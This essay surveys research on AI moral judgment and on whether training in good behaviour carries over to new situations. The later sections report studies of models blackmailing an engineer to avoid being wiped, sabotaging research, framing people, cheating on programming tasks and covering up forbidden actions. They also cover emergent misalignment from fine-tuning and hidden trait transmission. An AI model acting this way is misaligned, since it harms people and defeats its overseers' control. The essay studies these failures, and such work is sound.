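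Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

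The word "perceived" in the title matters because the raters recorded which advice they thought was better, which doesn't establish that it was better. Gary Marcus told *Scientific American* that such results should be treated with caution, given how hard the column's questions are. *The Ethicist* is also public, so GPT-4o's training data may have included some of Appiah's answers.

Style may explain some of the preference. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this argument about an earlier study in which people preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of university students. The argument is less convincing for a professional columnist like Appiah, who presumably writes well. But style could still matter, because Appiah writes to interest newspaper readers, while a chatbot is trained to please the people who rate its answers.

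In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on several parts of moral reasoning, including noticing what matters in a situation and recognising when more information is needed. On the usual short moral stories, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. Such stories leave out irrelevant details, which leaves the reader less to sort out. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the morally important details among irrelevant ones, several models did worse.

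Low scores also need careful interpretation. RIET Lab tested whether 12 leading models could apply a stated moral principle to a case. The models did poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of this was due to the required answer format and the framing of the task. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that most moral tests look only at the verdict, although people dispute which verdicts are right. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) try to address this in *MoReBench* with a test that grades the reasoning.

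### Consistency across wording, languages and cultures

A model that has a moral view should give the same answer when a question is rephrased. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* re-examines tests based on the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. The models' choices could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". This fault is similar to the bias towards the word "no", and it casts doubt on earlier claims that the models share human preferences.

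Other results are more favourable. In 2024 Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang asked several models 8,000 questions about values, with paraphrases and with translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. The models were fairly consistent across both, though less so on controversial subjects such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones. Those models are now old, and a survey question about values is easier to answer consistently than a dilemma.

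A model's moral judgments should sometimes differ across cultures. Delphi correctly judged that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive. The answer should change if the meal is in Delhi instead of Paris, but not if the question is translated into Hindi. A test must vary both the country and the language to detect a model that confuses the two.

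### A roadmap for testing moral competence

In 2026 Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed in *Nature* how to evaluate moral competence. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explained the proposal to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Haas and colleagues distinguish competence, which requires responding to morally relevant considerations, from merely giving appropriate answers. They regard competence as the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, in untested situations.

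Their main worry is that a model can give a good answer by imitating one, as it may with the trolley cases. They therefore want new cases, designed so that imitation leads to the wrong answer. They also want evaluators to repeat each case in different words and formats, and to vary many details, some relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine to keep a surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference. Because moral norms differ between cultures, they suggest an international effort to write culturally specific tests.

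In one of their examples, a married couple want a child but the husband is infertile, so his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic. Everyone involved knows and agrees. The child's genetic father is then the man it will call grandfather, and the man who raises it is its half-brother.

The plan does raise questions, such as whether anyone pressured the wife and what the parents will tell the child. But it isn't incest. The wife and her father-in-law have not had sex, and they are not related by blood, so the child doesn't face the genetic risk of having related parents. A model that relies on resemblance may still condemn the plan, because texts that mention a man, his wife, his father and a pregnancy together are mostly about something worse.

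Moore and Gottlieb, in *Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides, pair the clinic version with one in which the husband doesn't know that he is infertile, and his father insists on sex with the wife and on secrecy. A competent model should respond differently to the two. However, so might a model that merely noticed the reassuring words "licensed" and "consent". Changing one thing at a time gives a better test. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer:

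| | Follows the reasons | Reacts to the resemblance to incest | Reacts to reassuring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband's father donates, all agree | Acceptable, with reservations | Wrong | Acceptable |
| The same, on a Tuesday | Acceptable, with reservations | Wrong | Acceptable |
| The same, but the others deceive the husband about the donor | Wrong, because of the deception | Wrong | Acceptable, if the clinic is still "licensed" |
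| Wife's own father donates, all agree | Wrong, because the genetic parents are father and daughter | Wrong | Acceptable |

In the last row, only one word of the story has to change, from "his" father to "her" father, and no one lies or has sex in either version. To see the difference, a reader has to work out who is related to whom.

Some religious traditions forbid donor sperm, and their members would call even the first version wrong. They should still judge the last version worse and treat the detail about Tuesday as irrelevant. It is therefore safer to score how a model's judgment changes between versions than to score each verdict against an answer key. The same method can test a model's explanations. If a model gives deception as its reason for objecting to a plan, its objection should weaken once nobody is deceived.

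The clinic case is no longer unfamiliar, since it has appeared in *Nature* and in a university course. Evaluators will have to keep writing new cases and keep some of them private. A model will still draw on what it has read about consent, lying and kinship, but that doesn't make a good answer mere imitation, because people also judge strange cases by combining what they have learned from ordinary ones.

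May doubts that current models are competent in this sense, though he thinks future ones might be. In support of his doubt, one could cite verdicts that depend on how closely a story resembles familiar ones, or that change with the answer format. To show that models are competent, one would need cases they can't have read about, in which their verdicts change when morally relevant details are edited and their stated reasons predict which edits will change their verdicts. Such evidence still wouldn't show whether a model acts on its judgments.

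An empiricist can point out that 1,400 judgments brought Delphi most of the way to its final performance, but a nativist can give the usual reply that the model had already learned from people's writing. The empiricist's case would be more persuasive if a model learned about objects and people's goals from material with no moral verdicts in it, and then needed only about as many moral corrections as a child receives. If such a model learned the individual corrections but never extended them sensibly to new cases, the nativist would have the stronger case.

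## Whether trained moral behaviour carries over to new situations

Someone who knows that blackmail is wrong may still commit it. A language model quoted in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) does much the same in a fictional test. It reads a company's emails and learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It notes that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then does so anyway on the grounds that its goal is more important. Unlike the models that advised walking to the car wash, this model mentioned the fact that mattered, but it lacked the disposition to act on it.

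Psychopaths show little empathy or remorse, although many reason as well as anyone else. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that imprisoned psychopaths did not properly distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, which even young children can do. They also seldom mentioned the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. The philosopher Shaun Nichols used this evidence to argue that moral judgment takes more than information about rules. If psychopaths reason normally, their abnormal moral judgment is presumably due to a missing emotional response to other people's suffering.

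In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser concluded instead that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. They gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy volunteers, and all three groups showed the same pattern of answers. Their group of psychopaths was small, so they could have missed a modest difference. But in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 prisoners on moral and conventional rules, using a method that gave the prisoners no reason to call everything wrong in order to look reformed. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did.

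On either view, psychopaths lack something besides information. Nichols thinks they need it to judge well, and Cima and her co-authors think they need it to act well.

A machine could arguably do without sympathy, since training can change its tendencies directly. If training makes threats improbable enough, the model won't blackmail Kyle, whether or not it feels anything for him. A child who feels sympathy responds to suffering in all sorts of settings, and so doesn't need a separate lesson for every way of hurting someone. But a tendency produced by training might not extend beyond situations like the ones in the training data.

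### Training on refusals and training on advice

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, measured how often a model misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Its training in good conduct had consisted almost entirely of conversations with users, whereas in the tests it acted on its own and could use tools such as email. The researchers think it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

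They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, then trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not misbehave. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

Next they changed how the assistant explained itself. When generating the responses, they gave it extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted in every example, but it now said more about the ethics of the choice. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

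In the most efficient training data, the user rather than the assistant faced the dilemma and asked for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure. It asks why an earlier automatic response left 47,000 customers without power, and suggests that software should act alone only when the effects are small and easy to reverse.

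| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million | 0–1% |

The researchers also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not improve the overall result, but the model trained on advice did better than the other experimental models. Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from that training than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker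 evidence than the experiments.

The advice was also closer to the test than it looks. The researchers produced it from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. They had Claude derive principles from the summary and write scenarios to test those principles. The training examples therefore differed from the test in form, but people had chosen their moral content with this failure in mind. The audit is better evidence of general improvement because it covers more kinds of failure.

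### Why reasons might transfer better than answers

An example of good behaviour is compatible with many rules. Suppose an assistant declines to sabotage a rival AI. The rule it learned might be to leave rival systems alone, to do nothing when an email mentions a shutdown, or to avoid harming others to further its own goals. All three fit the example, just as both rules for forming yes/no questions fit "Is the man tall?", but only the last clearly forbids blackmailing Kyle.

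Explaining a refusal narrows down what the model might learn from it. If the assistant in a training example refuses and says that it won't deceive the people who rely on it, training makes the model more likely to give that reason as well as to refuse. In a new situation where someone would be deceived, the model is then more likely to mention the deception and refuse because of it. After the advice training, Claude considered five options in its response to the Kyle scenario. It rejected blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy, and accepted that the company had a right to replace it.

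This is a plausible explanation, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. The extra instructions also made the assistant more honest and deferential, so the model may have learned a character rather than a set of arguments. Training on advice was not enough by itself. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, close to its starting rate. The rewriting probably changed the recommendations as well as the reasons. A cleaner experiment would keep the recommendations the same and remove only the reasons.

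The explanations are also written for the user, and a model can give a good reason that had no effect on its choice. The low rates of misbehaviour show that something about the training affected what the model did, but not that the stated reasons were responsible.

### Principles and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution through documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They added stories about AIs that behave well, in which a narrator describes the character's thoughts. None of the stories were written to target the test, and many were about undramatic situations, such as a difficult conversation with a user. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was higher than in the other experiments because these models had received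 only a small amount of general chat training. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through further training with rewards.

Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less, though perhaps only because both recall and behaviour depend on the amount and quality of training. But the models answered questions about values differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". This suggests that a model can learn what a good character would say without fully taking on the character.

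OpenAI got a much less encouraging result from a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs affected behaviour in situations close to the ones they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

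Lindsey (2026) was also pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which he wrote on behalf of another team at Anthropic seven months after Kutasov's results. He said that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

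Lindsey's assessment is consistent with Kutasov's findings, since training on 10,000 correct refusals generalised poorly. Only some moral training carries over to new situations, and developers can't yet reliably predict which. For now, a low score on a test of fictional dilemmas is weak evidence about how a model will behave elsewhere, especially if its developers used that test to choose the training data.

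### When one kind of bad conduct spreads

Bad behaviour sometimes carries over much further than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

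*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that an earlier model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model.

The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared in a control condition where the user asked for the same insecure code to teach a security course. The model seemed to be learning from the intention behind the code, and people also consider intentions when they judge someone's character. However, Nadaf did not find this difference in a smaller model's answers. If anything, the educational version caused slightly more misbehaviour.

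The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects including health, law and personal finance. In each subject, bad advice led to broad misbehaviour, while good advice on the same subject did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

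Wang and colleagues also found that further training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, even though the misbehaviour had come from training on code. But such retraining may hide misbehaviour without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which general tests no longer detected the misbehaviour after further training on harmless examples, but prompts resembling the original training still brought it out.

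### How a model connects moral traits

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain is more likely than an honest expert to give harmful car advice, so training on such advice strengthens whatever the model uses to imitate villains, and the model then behaves like a villain on other subjects too. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this idea to post-training in general in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, post-training selects and refines one character, the assistant, from the many the model can play.

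Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model caused misbehaviour, and weakening it in the badly trained models reduced misbehaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in other models to web documents about villains and domination.

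Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model takes on a whole new character. They used the model's internal representations from before the training to measure how similar various prompts were to the bad training examples. The more similar a prompt was, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be (average correlation about 0.73). Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Presenting the same content as programming tasks instead of ordinary conversation cut the effect roughly in half. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the spread is broad but uneven, and partly predictable from the model's state before training.

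One of Li and colleagues' training sets taught a model unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and contained no bad advice. Training on it also caused misbehaviour, and shifted the model's internal activity in a similar direction to training on bad medical advice (a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means the same direction). In another model, the shifts caused by bad medical advice and insecure code, both of which can hurt people, had a similarity of about zero.

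The links between a model's traits therefore don't closely match moral connections, since a taste for bad recorder music, for example, has no obvious moral connection to crime. The model has probably learned loose associations from human writing, in which odd tastes, bad advice and villainy may mark a speaker who says the opposite of what people expect.

Good behaviour learned in one area can also carry over to others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained two OpenAI models on the same material except for 5% of it. For that 5%, one model received ordinary tasks and the other received conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. The second model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11 percentage points on average. Its score for not cheating on impossible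 programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, still far below the maximum of 1.

The same researchers compared the scores of many OpenAI models on a wide range of tests of good behaviour and found an average correlation between tests of only about 0.11. This is higher than chance would produce, so the traits have something in common. But if models had a single trait of goodness, one that did well on honesty should also do well on most of the other tests. With a correlation this low, we can predict little about whether a model will cheat from knowing that it is honest.

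### Who chose the data

The models learned all of this behaviour from data, but people had selected that data to teach it. Anthropic wrote the constitution, had Claude produce examples that fitted it, and kept changing the data until the test results improved. OpenAI wrote descriptions of the traits it wanted and rewarded answers that showed them. The models learned from data alone only if "data" is defined broadly enough to include people's moral judgments.

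When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written documents about villains, the models did not reliably become misaligned. They did when the researchers turned the same content into questions and answers, so the format of training data can matter as much as its content.

Developers can choose a model's training data without knowing everything the model will learn from it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned, even though a reader would have found nothing wrong with the sequences.

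Adults also guide children's moral education by choosing stories for them and correcting their behaviour, and many explain why an act was wrong by pointing to its effect on someone else. The psychologist Martin Hoffman called this *induction*, and found that children whose parents relied on it tended to show more guilt and concern for others than those whose parents relied on threats and punishment. This resembles the advantage of reasons over bare refusals, but the evidence is mostly correlational, and parents may find it easier to reason with children who are already considerate.

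Stories about good behaviour may help children too. In a 2014 study by Kang Lee and colleagues, children who heard a story in which the young George Washington confessed to damaging a cherry tree were more likely to admit they had peeked at a toy. *Pinocchio* and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which lying ends badly, made no difference.

The amount of instruction a model receives is sometimes comparable to the amount of speech a child hears. Three million tokens of advice is a little over two million words, roughly what a child hears in four months to a year, though little of what a child hears is about ethics. The documents about the constitution eventually came to more than 300 million tokens, several times as many words as a child hears by the age of ten. In both cases the model had already been trained on a great deal of text about how people treat each other, whereas a child receives moral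 instruction while she is still learning what people are like.

A child can also see the effects of her actions. If she hits her brother, he cries, and if Nichols is right, her reaction to his crying is part of what makes the rule against hitting a moral one for her. A child with strong psychopathic traits may be much less moved by the same explanations, which suggests that moral instruction depends on something the learner brings to it. A language model brings mostly what it picked up in pretraining, which includes how villains speak and act.
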